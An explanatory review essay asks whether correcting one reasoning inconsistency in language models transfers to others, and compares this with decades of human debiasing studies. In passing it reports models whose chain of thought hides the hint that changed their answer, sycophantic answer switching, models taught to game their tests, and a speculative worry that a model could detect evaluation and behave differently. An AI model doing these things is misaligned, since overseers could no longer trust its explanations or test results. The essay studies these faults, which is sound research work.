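# Whether fixing one kind of reasoning inconsistency in language models fixes others

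## What it means for a correction to transfer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give inconsistent answers, meaning answers that cannot all be right or that differ only because of something irrelevant in the question. Developers can train against such a fault by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The correction has transferred if the model also improves on a fault that the examples did not cover. Transfer matters because developers can only train against faults that somebody has noticed. Psychologists have asked whether training transfers in people since at least 1901.

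Suppose a language model is inconsistent in three ways. It answers A to a multiple-choice question, but answers B if the user adds that B looks right. In separate conversations, it gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. And when a hint in the prompt determines its answer, its explanation doesn't mention the hint. The question is whether training the model not to switch from A to B would also make its two probabilities add up to 100% or its explanation mention the hint.

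Real models show all of this. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about oil spills put to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. In its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, GPT-3.5 wrote that spills leave plants with fewer nutrients, which pointed to A. When the prompt was biased towards B, it wrote that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients, and it did not mention the bias. This omission is common in newer models too. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. The 12 reasoning models tested, all with downloadable weights, acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of those cases.

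The results for probabilities are more mixed. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) sets its threshold for failure at a pair of forecasts such as 50% and 60%. The newest models mostly pass a check this simple. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found that the probabilities seven current models gave to a complete set of alternatives typically summed to within 0.02 of one. The same models did worse on a longer calculation. For example, the probability that a factory will close should equal a weighted average of its probability if a newspaper reporting on the closure is careful and its probability if the newspaper is careless. In three of the seven models, sizeable contradictions of this kind persisted however Potash worded the questions.

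One fault can also worsen another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for the probabilities of logically related stock movements, each in a separate session. Contradictions grew when every request included a note from a user who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Presumably the model shifts its estimates for both an event and its negation toward 70%, so the two don't sum to one. A model that had learned to ignore users' guesses would avoid these added contradictions but still produce the ones that occur without the note, and Andrews and Sarkar found some of those in all fifteen models they tested.

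Part of the effect on explanations would follow automatically, because a user's suggestion that no longer changes the answer leaves no influence to disclose. Young's percentages count only cases where the hint did change the answer, so training could make such cases rare without changing the rate of acknowledgement. Whether the model's explanations have become more faithful, meaning closer to what led to its answers, is a separate question.

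### Consistency as a relation between answers

The switch from A to B breaks an invariance, a rule that a certain change to the question should leave the answer the same. If *f* is the model and *g* is the change (here, adding the user's opinion), invariance requires f(g(x)) = f(x) for every question x. The pair of forecasts breaks an equivariance, a rule that a change to the question should change the answer in a specific way: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)). For a negation, *g* adds "not" to the question and g′ turns a probability p into 1 − p, so a forecast of 50% should have stayed at 50%.

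Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put both under a single training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning scores one question and one answer at a time, and an answer that flatters the user can look perfectly sound on its own. Their objective scores a whole set of answers jointly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1),\,\dots,\,y_n \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]$$

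Here x₁ to xₙ are related questions, and y₁ to yₙ are the answers that a model with parameters θ gives to each of them separately. The function φ scores the answers as a set, and 𝔼 is the average over the answers the model might give. Training adjusts θ to maximize this average. In its simplest form, φ is 0 when the answers are related in the required way and −1 otherwise. In the suggested-answer example, the questions differ only in what the user seems to prefer, so the answers must mean the same thing. In the forecasting example, the answers must sum to one.

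The undisclosed hint is a little harder to handle because one of the outputs describes the others. Here φ compares the chain of thought with the model's behaviour on an altered prompt and checks whether the factors named in the reasoning explain how the answer changes.

Pres and colleagues call their subject "self-consistency", but that term already names an unrelated technique. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many chains of thought for the same question and took a majority vote over the final answers. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting doesn't change the model or compare its answers to different questions. It can remove random slips, but it cannot do much about a contradiction that recurs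 every time, and many do. When Andrews and Sarkar put each of their questions to GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of the answers were identical across all five, and averaging the repeats made the forecasts only modestly more coherent.

### How far a correction can reach

"Transfer" covers results of very different strength. For a model fine-tuned to resist suggested answers on, say, school science questions, they form a ladder:

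1. New examples of the same fault: other science questions with a suggestion in them, or the suggestion in other words.
2. New tasks: the same kind of suggestion attached to logic puzzles or questions about law.
3. Related faults: the model no longer drops a correct answer when the user merely asks "Are you sure?"
4. Unrelated faults: its forecasts for an event and its negation now sum to one.
5. Later time or later training: the correction is still there after months of use, or after the developer has fine-tuned the model again for some other purpose.

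Near transfer means that a correction works on new examples, and far transfer means that it works on new tasks or other faults. Durability is separate from how far a correction transfers, since one that reaches unrelated faults may fade while a narrow one lasts. The line between related and unrelated faults is also unclear, because before an experiment people sort faults by how they look, and a model may well process two similar-looking faults quite differently.

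### One cause or many habits

Pres and colleagues think that sycophancy (siding with the user at the expense of accuracy), incomplete logical inference and confident error all arise because training that scores each answer alone does not penalise a model for contradicting itself elsewhere. If they are right, training on a few relations might teach a model something like consistency in general. They compare this to instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, and which leads models to follow instructions even in formats that the examples never contained. Their position paper contains no experiment that tests the comparison, and they say only that such transfer may happen.

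The inference also has a gap, because a shared cause in the training procedure can produce separate faults in the trained model. Training that never scores answers jointly could leave many unrelated faults in place, each needing its own fix. The fact that one formula covers them all doesn't support the inference either, since φ can stand for almost any relation.

The rival view, that each fault is a separate habit, has a precedent much older than computing. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practise a narrow skill and tested them on similar ones before and after. In one experiment, subjects marked every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s* until they were much faster. In another, they estimated the areas of rectangles, learning the true area after each guess. They improved, but the gain was smaller with other shapes.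 Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice in one function rarely improves another equally, however similar the two seem, and may even harm it. Where practice did spread, they attributed it to identical elements, the parts that two tasks share. For example, a subject who has learned what 49 square centimetres looks like as a rectangle can compare a triangle with that memory, and one who has noticed that they tend to guess too low can correct for it with any shape.

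In a language model, the identical element might be something like disregarding a sentence in which the user states an opinion. That would help with any prompt that contains such a sentence, but not with the pair of forecasts at 50% and 60%, because neither question contains one.

The two views differ on the upper rungs of the ladder. If the faults share a cause that fine-tuning can affect, then training against suggested answers should also improve the forecasts, and it should matter little how similar the trained and untested faults look on the surface. Adding relations to the training set should help with the relations left out. If the faults are separate habits, gains should shrink as the overlap shrinks, reach zero at some point, and occasionally turn negative. Success on new examples and new tasks is compatible with both views, so a result confined to those rungs, however large, does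 not decide between them.

A correlation between faults does not show that correcting one would correct the other. Thorndike and Woodworth recognized that two abilities can go together without training in one improving the other. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests of fifteen models, those with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This may suggest one underlying quality, but testing for transfer requires training against one fault and measuring another.

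### Objections to training for consistency

Pres and colleagues consider the objection that their proposal only moves the difficulty, from saying what a good answer is to saying which answers must agree. They reply that it is easier to tell whether two responses conflict than to write the right one, and that language models can do much of the judging. That seems right for negations, but it is less clear for users' suggestions, because someone still has to decide which suggestions are irrelevant. A user's stated preference should not change the answer to a chemistry question, but Pres and colleagues want models to adapt to a user's declared values on questions where groups of people disagree.

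Some bad behaviour is consistent. A model can avoid contradiction by being so vague or cautious that it commits to nothing. For example, a forecaster that assigns 50% to everything never fails the negation check. Andrews and Sarkar describe the opposite extreme, a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its probabilities are coherent but useless. Pres and colleagues acknowledge these degenerate solutions and conclude that consistency training should not be used alone. They would combine it with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or add a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

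They concede more on other points. Consistency training might make a model rigid where it ought to respond to context, and they leave how serious this problem is as an open empirical question. They also grant that larger general-purpose models have often made hand-built structure in machine learning obsolete, but they reply that they constrain behaviour and leave the architecture free. Their most speculative worry is that strong pressure towards consistency could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which might help it detect when it is being evaluated and act accordingly. They respond that a model able to describe its own behaviour reliably is easier to oversee. That reply works only if the descriptions are faithful, which is one of the things the training is supposed to bring about.

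### What a test of transfer needs

A test of transfer needs, above all, a held-out fault, which researchers use only for testing and never for training. If they train against nine faults and all nine improve, they may have made one general repair or nine small ones. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects its probabilities by checking related forecasts against each other. It became more consistent on the checks they had optimised for, but not on held-out ones.

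A study of transfer also needs a control for fine-tuning itself, because almost any further training shifts a model's behaviour. Without one, the study would credit the consistency method with gains that come from fine-tuning alone. Chua and colleagues' method fine-tunes a model to give the same response with a cue as it gave without one. As a control, they also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its own answers to prompts that contained no cues. Before this control training, the model chose a wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when a user suggested it. Afterwards, the increase was 16 points. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports the same effect in models deliberately taught to game their tests. Plain training on a model's own answers reduced the gaming in 70% of runs, compared with 63% for five consistency methods combined.

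The last requirement is a check on accuracy. As Africa and Mani write, "Consistency is not the same as correctness", and a model can reach agreement by giving up the better of two answers. In each of the seven models Potash tested, larger contradictions went with larger errors, but a contradiction alone is not enough to identify which answer to change. When Potash recomputed a model's forecast from that model's own component probabilities, the result was closer to the truth than the direct forecast in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Training the models to move their direct forecasts towards the recomputed ones would make all seven more consistent, but would more often than not move a forecast towards the less accurate number.

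## Laboratory experiments that train people out of a bias

In psychology, debiasing means any training or procedure meant to reduce a systematic error in judgement. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists doubted that such training could generalize. Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments had helped discredit "formal discipline", the doctrine that studying an abstract subject such as logic improves reasoning about everything else. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, complained that psychologists had rejected the doctrine on "rather scant evidence", and they found that graduate training in psychology and medicine had large effects on reasoning.

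Years of graduate study change many things at once, though. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to a short lesson and then test them on problems the lesson did not cover.

### The law of large numbers

By the law of large numbers, a large random sample usually resembles its population more closely than a small one does, but people often ignore this in everyday life. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) tested whether a 25-minute lesson could get them to apply it. The test problems were short stories. In one, a traveller named Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and concludes that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. To answer well, a participant had to point out that Keith had seen far fewer plays than the old man.

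The stories came from three domains. Some, like Keith's, involved an obvious chance device. Others concerned measurable things, such as a basketball player's talent, and the rest concerned personal impressions, such as how much a student would like a college. People found the law easiest to apply to chance devices and hardest to apply to impressions. Across all groups in the first experiment, they used a statistical idea in 75% of answers about chance devices, 48% of those about measurable things and 33% of those about impressions.

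That experiment had 347 participants, adults and high school students from New Jersey, in five groups. One group read four pages about sampling and watched the experimenter draw gumballs from an urn. Another read three stories with worked answers. A third did both. The other two groups had no real lesson, but one read a one-sentence definition of the law so that Fong and colleagues could see whether a reminder alone would help.

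| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those answers that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| Definition only | 44% | 58% |
| Rule and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Rule, urn and examples | 64% | 71% |

The worked examples all came from the measurable domain, yet they raised performance on problems about slot machines and colleges about as much as on those about basketball. A second experiment, with 166 Michigan undergraduates, varied the domain of the examples. All three trained groups learned the rule, and each saw examples from only one domain. Across the full set of stories, the untrained group used statistical ideas in 53% of answers, compared with 72% for the group given examples about chance devices, 81% for measurable things and 79% for impressions. Studying a domain gave people no special advantage in it, and the group that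 studied chance devices did slightly worse on them than the other two trained groups.

This is far transfer in subject matter, since a lesson about basketball helped with choosing a college. The experiment did not test transfer to a different fault, because every scored story required the same law or its close relative, regression to the mean (the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one).

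Fong and colleagues included stories with large samples to check whether the lesson also led people to complain about sample size when they shouldn't, and found that it did so slightly. On three of the seven problems that could reveal this mistake, trained people wrongly called the sample too small about 16% of the time, compared with 10% for untrained people. On the other four, training made no visible difference.

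A more serious worry is that the test booklet told trained participants that the law might help with many of the problems. This encouragement had no effect on the definition-only group, who had no lesson, but trained participants might still have needed it to think of using the law.

The last of the four experiments omitted the hint. An interviewer telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and said she was surveying students' opinions on sports. She asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that the winner has probably had an exceptionally good year that he is unlikely to repeat. At the start of term 16% gave such an answer, and at the end 37% did. On a question about early-season batting averages, the share of statistical answers rose from 50% to 70%. Answers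 to two other questions did not improve, and Fong and colleagues say they cannot explain why. They did not compare these men with students who were not taking statistics, so some of the gain may come from a term at university. Still, none of the men suspected that the survey was connected to the course, so the result is hard to attribute to prompting.

Fong and Nisbett looked at delay more directly in 1991. They taught people the law of large numbers in one of two domains and tested them on both. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) report in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* that the domain people had studied made no difference immediately after the lesson, but two weeks later they did better in the domain they had been taught. An immediate test can therefore make a lesson look more general than it will be later. Fong and colleagues had anticipated this in 1986, when they noted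 that their participants still had the rule fresh in mind during the test.

In *Statistical Reasoning*, a reply to the 1991 paper, Ploger and Wilson (1991) accepted that training had produced a statistically significant improvement, but objected that most of the college students still didn't apply the training to the problems. The telephone survey fits their objection, since 63% of the men explained the rookie's decline without statistics after a full course in the subject.

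### Why logic was harder to teach

The standard test of conditional reasoning is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People choose which cards they must turn over to check the rule that if a card's letter is A, its number is 4. The right choice is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with another number breaks the rule. Many people choose the 4, which cannot break the rule. Yet people have no trouble with the same problem when the rule is that a sealed envelope must carry a 50-lire stamp.

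One explanation is that people have no general grasp of "if" and only remember how particular rules work. Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver (1986) proposed an intermediate account, in which people understand many rules through schemas, general patterns for reasoning about things like permissions and obligations. For example, to enforce the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, one checks the age of the person with the beer and the glass of the person who is under 18. Those two people correspond to the A and the 7. *Evoking the Permission Schema* (Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak, 1993) states that a schema should help only if the rule's content evokes it and the schema's own rules line up with those of logic.

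Based on the theory, Cheng and her co-authors taught people the obligation schema in abstract form: if precondition P is satisfied, action A must be taken. According to Aczel and colleagues, this improved performance only on versions of the selection task where people could use the obligation rule. Teaching logic itself was less effective. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reports that logic training helped only when people received both the abstract principles and concrete examples to practise on.

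With the law of large numbers, either part of the training had been enough alone, probably because people already have a rough version of that law. Before any training, participants gave statistical answers to slightly more than 20% of even the hardest stories, the ones about impressions. Fong and colleagues had deliberately left out problems that almost nobody answers statistically, and they warn that a brief lesson may not work on those. Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987) concluded in *Teaching reasoning* that brief formal training in a rule can improve everyday reasoning, but they based this on rules that people already partly know. The logician's "if" does not seem to be such a rule, although everyone is familiar with obligations.

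The lesson on obligations helped people with problems about new content, but only when those problems involved obligations. This resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of identical elements, except that the tasks here share an abstract pattern, so one could not predict the limit of the gain from the problems' surface similarity.

### Training against several biases at once

Later, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) built computer games and instructional videos to reduce several biases in one session. According to Axt and To, the interactive training first provokes confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes), then gives players feedback on how biased they were and shows experts explaining the error. Players showed less confirmation bias in a new situation afterwards. In a second experiment, the method also reduced anchoring (letting a number seen earlier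 pull an estimate towards it) and errors of representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks).

The second experiment used a new game that taught the other biases directly, so its result does not show transfer from one bias to others. It shows that the same format works for several biases, and each gain is near transfer, from the examples in the game to new questions about the same bias. Axt and To separately mention a game that evokes confirmation bias and had lasting effects on the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining what people do by their character when the situation is responsible. This would be far transfer only if the game had not also taught people about the attribution error, and the first of Morewedge and colleagues' games covered both biases.

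Aczel and colleagues covered the widest range of biases, testing 154 Hungarian university students on ten. They wanted to know whether people learn more from comparing cases than from hearing about them. In their "analogical" training, groups of two or three students read stories that differed on the surface but contained the same bias, and worked out what the stories had in common. The trainer then explained the bias. The students recalled or imagined occasions when they might commit it, learned ways to avoid it, and discussed how they would use those methods. In the "awareness" training, students listened to a presentation with the same examples and advice.

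Two groups of 50 students each attended a three-hour session that covered all ten biases. One group had analogical training for six of them and awareness training for the other four, and the second group had the reverse. The remaining 54 students had no training. Everyone took an online test the day before the sessions and a different version four weeks after the sessions. The test had one question on each bias except the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take), which the format could not measure.

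Students improved on only one cluster, which Aczel and colleagues call the statistical biases: ignoring sample size, neglecting base rates (how common something is to begin with), overlooking regression to the mean, and misjudging whether two things go together. Students with analogical training improved more than the untrained group on the combined score for these four. Those with awareness training fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group. When Aczel and colleagues analysed the four separately, only sample size showed a significant effect. They found no significant improvement in framing, anchoring, sunk costs, outcome bias or overconfidence.

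This evidence is fairly thin. The test for the statistical cluster gave a p-value of 0.02, meaning a difference this large would turn up about one time in fifty if training had no effect. Aczel and colleagues ran six such tests, and the usual correction for six tests requires a p-value below about 0.008. A single question per bias is also a coarse measure, so the five null results do not show that training had no effect on those biases. The positive result is more believable because it agrees with older work, in which Fong and colleagues successfully taught people about sample size thirty years earlier.

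The design also cannot show transfer between biases, because both trained groups had been taught about every bias in the test. It measures near transfer, to new scenarios, after a month.

Aczel and colleagues offer an explanation that bears on what training can fix. Some errors happen because a person lacks the relevant knowledge, and others because the person has it but doesn't stop an intuitive answer in time. The researchers suggest that statistical biases more often come from missing knowledge, and that comparing cases is a good way to teach the missing principle. Before training, only 16% of the students answered the sample-size question correctly, the lowest score of the nine. But only 35% answered the overconfidence question correctly and 42% the sunk-cost question, so those biases also left plenty of room for improvement.

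A better case of transfer between tasks appears in their review of earlier work. It concerns the Acquiring Company Problem, in which a buyer must make an offer for a firm. The firm is worth 50% more to the buyer than to its present owner, but only the owner knows what it is worth now. Suppose that its present value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The owner will accept an offer of *p* only if the firm is worth less than *p*, so the firms that change hands at that price are worth *p*/2 on average to their owners. To the buyer they are worth

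$$1.5 \times \frac{p}{2} = 0.75\,p$$

The buyer loses a quarter of the price on average, whatever the offer, so the best offer is zero. Fewer than 10% of people see this, mainly because they overlook what the owner knows and how the owner will act on it.

Aczel and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants did better on the Acquiring Company Problem after they had to understand how two other puzzles differ. One was the Monty Hall game, in which a host who knows where a prize is opens an empty door. The other was a bargaining game with several players. None of the training concerned buying companies, so this is far transfer to a new task. Again, the tasks are similar at an abstract level, since they all require attention to the rules and to the other parties' decisions.

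### Short explanations and first answers

The psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues in Paris use much shorter training, and they ask at what stage of thinking it takes effect. One of their main tasks is the bat-and-ball problem. In its original form, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so

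$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, \qquad x = 0.05$$

The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer comes from treating "$1.00 more than the ball" as though it were simply "$1.00".

A person could reach the correct answer to this problem by thinking of 10 cents, checking it and correcting it, or by thinking of 5 cents straight away. The two-response method distinguishes these possibilities. Participants first memorize a pattern of four dots in a grid. They then see the problem and have a few seconds to give the first answer that comes to mind. The deadline and the memory task leave them little capacity to work anything out. After identifying the pattern they memorized, they see the same problem again and can take as long as they like to give a second answer.

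Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, used this method with 147 native French speakers to see whether results from English speakers would hold in another language. The first of their three tasks was a version of bat-and-ball about adults and children in a park. In the second, on base rates, participants learned that a study included 996 writers and 4 construction workers, and that one person drawn at random from it was strong. They had to say which group the person probably belonged to. The third tested the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. For example, a man who studied astronomy may seem more likely to be "a longshoreman and a stargazer" than "a longshoreman". He can't be, because everyone who is both is also a longshoreman.

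For each task, the 70 people in the trained group solved three practice problems and read a brief explanation after each. The explanations gave the right answer and the usual wrong one, and for bat-and-ball problems they used plain arithmetic to show why the wrong answer fails. Franiatte and colleagues left out algebra to avoid making people anxious about mathematics. The 77 people in the control group solved the same practice problems without explanations.

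The share of correct first answers rose from 37.8% before the explanations to 82.8% afterwards in the trained group, and from 32.8% to 39.2% in the control group. For answers given after reflection, it rose from 51.5% to 84.2% in the trained group and from 42.8% to 44.2% in the control group. After training, people corrected themselves less often because they usually had the right answer from the start. An earlier study with English speakers found similar results, with first-answer accuracy rising 42 points, compared with 45 in the French study.

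These effects are very large for a few short paragraphs of text. The sample was unusually well educated, with 135 of the 147 participants reporting a university degree. Although 95 participants had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, excluding them did not change the conclusions. More importantly, the experiment tested near transfer, because each explanation concerned the same type of task as the test that immediately followed it. For example, people read why an apple does not cost 40 cents and then had to work out how many children were in a park.

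### A rule, a habit of checking, or a recognised question

A person who improves after training may have learned a principle, become more careful, or learned to recognise a certain kind of question. Learning a principle should help wherever the principle applies, being more careful should help a little with almost everything, and recognising a kind of question should help only with questions of that kind.

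Carefulness can't be the main explanation of the French results, because the first answers improved so much, and participants gave those in a hurry while their memory was occupied. Participants also hadn't simply learned to distrust whatever came to mind. Franiatte and colleagues mixed in control problems on which the obvious answer is right, for example by saying that the park contains 100 adults, without "more than". Participants kept answering about 90% of these correctly, but would have started to fail them if they had been rejecting their first impulse.

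However, the control problems do not rule out recognition, because simple tricks give the right answer on them too. A participant could have picked the bigger group in every base-rate question, refused any option containing "and" in the conjunction problems, and halved the tempting number in the park problem whenever the words "more than" appeared. Participants who chose to explain an answer in writing often did so correctly, which suggests that many understood more than a trick, but each task had only one such question, at the end.

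The design also allows a rough estimate of how much an explanation of one task helped with the others. Participants did the three tasks in random order, with a test before and after each set of explanations, so on average two thirds of the trained group's "before" tests followed an explanation of another task. If explanations had carried over completely, first-answer scores on those tests would have been near 83%, and the group's average across all "before" tests would have been about 66%. It was 37.8%, only 5 points above the control group. For answers after reflection, the gap was 8.7 points, or roughly two standard errors. That gap could come from a slight gain in carefulness, which would show up when people have time to think, or from chance differences between the groups. Either way, most of the benefit was limited to the task being explained.

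The law-of-large-numbers experiments give stronger evidence that people learned a general principle. Slot machines and colleges have little in common on the surface, and participants' written answers showed that they used statistical reasoning both more often and better. But people can know a principle without noticing that it applies. In another experiment, Fong and colleagues asked why a second visit to a restaurant is so often disappointing when the first meal was excellent. Only 5% of undergraduates with no statistical training gave a statistical explanation, but 50% did when the diner in the story chose meals by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read. That detail made chance easier to notice, without teaching any statistics or improving the quality of the statistical answers. Failing to notice that a principle applies may also explain the result after two weeks. If people remember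 the law but come to associate it with the stories they learned it from, they will think of it less often elsewhere.

Evidence for a habit of checking comes from a different kind of lesson. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, describe a brief online training from their earlier work. Participants answered three questions, each of which exposed a different bias, and read explanations of the answers. They then wrote down what they had learned, and the session ended with an instruction to rely on reflection in the next task. Their scores rose on the Cognitive Reflection Test-2, a set of trick questions that the training had not covered. A typical one asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. (The answer is second.)

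This counts as far transfer, but the lesson may have added little knowledge. In the same earlier work, people also scored higher without any teaching when they had to justify each answer in a sentence or more. They evidently already had the knowledge they needed but had not been using it. An instruction to reflect could have the same effect for as long as people remember to follow it. It would do less for someone who has never learned why a small sample can mislead.

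## Whether debiasing lasts and reaches real decisions

Most of these laboratory experiments tested people soon after training, and nearly all the participants knew that a researcher was studying their reasoning. In ordinary life, people get no warning that a bias may affect a decision, and their training may be months old. Few researchers have checked whether training still works under those conditions.

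### Twelve studies out of fifty-two

*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviewed experiments on whether the effects of debiasing training last and transfer to other settings. To count as a test of retention, a study had to measure the bias at least two weeks after training. The standard for transfer was stricter, requiring people to behave better in realistic conditions unlike those of the training, without knowing that anyone was measuring their bias. Meeting this standard would not show transfer to a different fault, because the bias measured could be the same one the training had covered.

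Korteling and colleagues found 52 studies in their search. They discarded 29 that did not properly investigate ways of reducing a cognitive bias, including 15 that were not experiments. They also discarded six that tested only near transfer and five that tested neither transfer nor retention. All 12 remaining studies measured retention, and one also measured transfer.

The findings on retention are fairly encouraging. Eleven of the 12 studies used games or videos, and most of them found that people who had played a game were still less biased 8 to 12 weeks later. In one experiment on anchoring and representativeness, however, the effects of a slideshow and of a game had each shrunk significantly after four weeks, although combining the two had a lasting effect. No follow-up went beyond 12 weeks, and Korteling and colleagues think a proper test would take at least a year. The games also covered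 only six biases, all of which matter to military intelligence analysts.

Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to say that training will substantially improve real-life decisions. They suspect that people often learn a "trick" for one kind of task without improving their underlying competence. They argue that if training addressed the cause of a bias, transfer should be easier to demonstrate, and they trace many biases to how the brain works and evolved.

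The first conclusion seems right, but the argument about tricks is weaker. Only one study looked for transfer in the field, and it found some. Other evidence is missing because nobody ran the tests, or because the tests failed and went unpublished, a possibility Korteling and colleagues raise. They also left out work on reasoning more broadly, such as Fong and Nisbett's two-week follow-up on the law of large numbers.

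A wider search found only a few more field tests. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024) collected 100 experiments from articles published between 1986 and 2022. Of the 32 that tried to debias people, 23 took place in a laboratory and five in the field. Of the 62 that instead changed how a choice was presented, a larger share, 22, took place in the field.

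### The racing case

The 2021 review includes only one transfer study, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019). HEC Paris, a business school, offered graduate students a free session to improve their "managerial decision-making ability". All but two of the 318 students volunteered, and they chose from dates spread over 20 days.

At the session, they played one of Morewedge and colleagues' games for 80 to 100 minutes. The player is an amateur detective searching for a neighbour who is caught up in corporate fraud, and eight decisions along the way invite confirmation bias. After the feedback and expert explanations, each level ends with practice problems. Some of these use Wason's selection task. Others ask how to find out whether honey made a cake turn out well, when the baker had changed two other ingredients too. (The answer is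 to bake it again without the honey and keep the other changes.)

The students also solved a business case in one of their regular classes. The syllabus did not mention the case, different staff ran it, and nothing connected it with the game. Only some of the students had played the game by then.

Each student had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day, in a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The potential rewards favoured racing if the engine was unlikely to fail. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed before, and it looked inconclusive. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the races without a failure. Only a student who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

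Sellier and colleagues analysed the 290 students who were sure they did not know the case. Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students (p = 0.02). As a proportion of the untrained rate, the reduction is

$$\frac{72.2 - 58.8}{72.2} \approx 19\%$$

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally gave this figure as 29%, which does not match the percentages it reports. The abstract on the journal's website now gives 19%. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students who showed transfer, and dismissed it as low. The groups differed by about 13 percentage points, and most of the trained students still made the wrong decision.

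The main weakness is that students picked their own training dates, and those who signed up early may have been better decision makers to begin with. Sellier and colleagues still found the effect after adjusting for grades, admission test scores and Cognitive Reflection Test scores, and when they compared only students who had played within a day of the case, before or after. In that group, 50% of the students who had already trained chose to race, compared with 85.7% of those who had not yet trained. But the group had only 50 students, and the 95% interval for the difference was about 6 to 54 percentage points. Sellier and colleagues also did not preregister their analysis.

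It is also unclear what the game changed. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing in their written justifications than untrained students did, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. But they did not give reliably more arguments against racing, and they paid no more attention to temperature. Sellier and colleagues think this suggests the students had stopped looking only for support, but acknowledge that the students may have written their reasons to fit a decision they had already made.

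The game may also have made people more cautious without improving their reasoning. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but this did not explain the effect on their choices. Still, confidence in a decision differs from willingness to take a risk, and the cautious option here was also the correct one. A second case in which the data favoured racing would have helped to separate caution from better reasoning.

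Sellier and colleagues found no sign that the effect of training faded over time. Among students who had played the training game no more than 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 students who had played it 43 to 52 days before, and the difference was not significant. However, the rate for those 57 students was only 9 percentage points below that of untrained students, with a standard error of nearly 8 points, so their result alone does not establish an effect after six weeks.

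Two of the three researchers later worked on a study with professionals, *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). It supports the claim that training can reduce confirmation bias, but repeating the racing case with random assignment would be a more direct test.

### Police officers and forecasters

*A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) reports a stronger test, a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers. Officers in the trained group attended four sessions of four hours each. They learned to recognise stressful situations and the biases that come with them, such as assuming the worst, taking a person's behaviour personally and confirmation bias. They practised looking for other explanations and asking themselves what they might be missing.

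Over the next four months, trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less than the control group, according to the department's records. They also made 23% fewer discretionary arrests, for charges such as disorderly conduct. An index of their other activity, including traffic stops and firearm recoveries, did not fall, so they had not simply become passive. They also took fewer days off for injuries on duty.

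The effects appeared to shrink later in the year, but Dube and colleagues could not say when. Their estimates for the later months were too imprecise to distinguish from the early ones, and most were also indistinguishable from zero. The researchers expect officers would need refresher training.

One result comes close to showing that fixing one fault reduces another. Arrests of Black people fell by 11%, with no corresponding change for other groups, although the course did not focus on racial bias. Dube and colleagues suggest that officers who think more deliberately are less likely to act on their prejudices. But the trial measured arrests, not prejudice. The same pattern could appear without any change in racial bias if the arrests that officers learned to avoid had mostly been of Black people.

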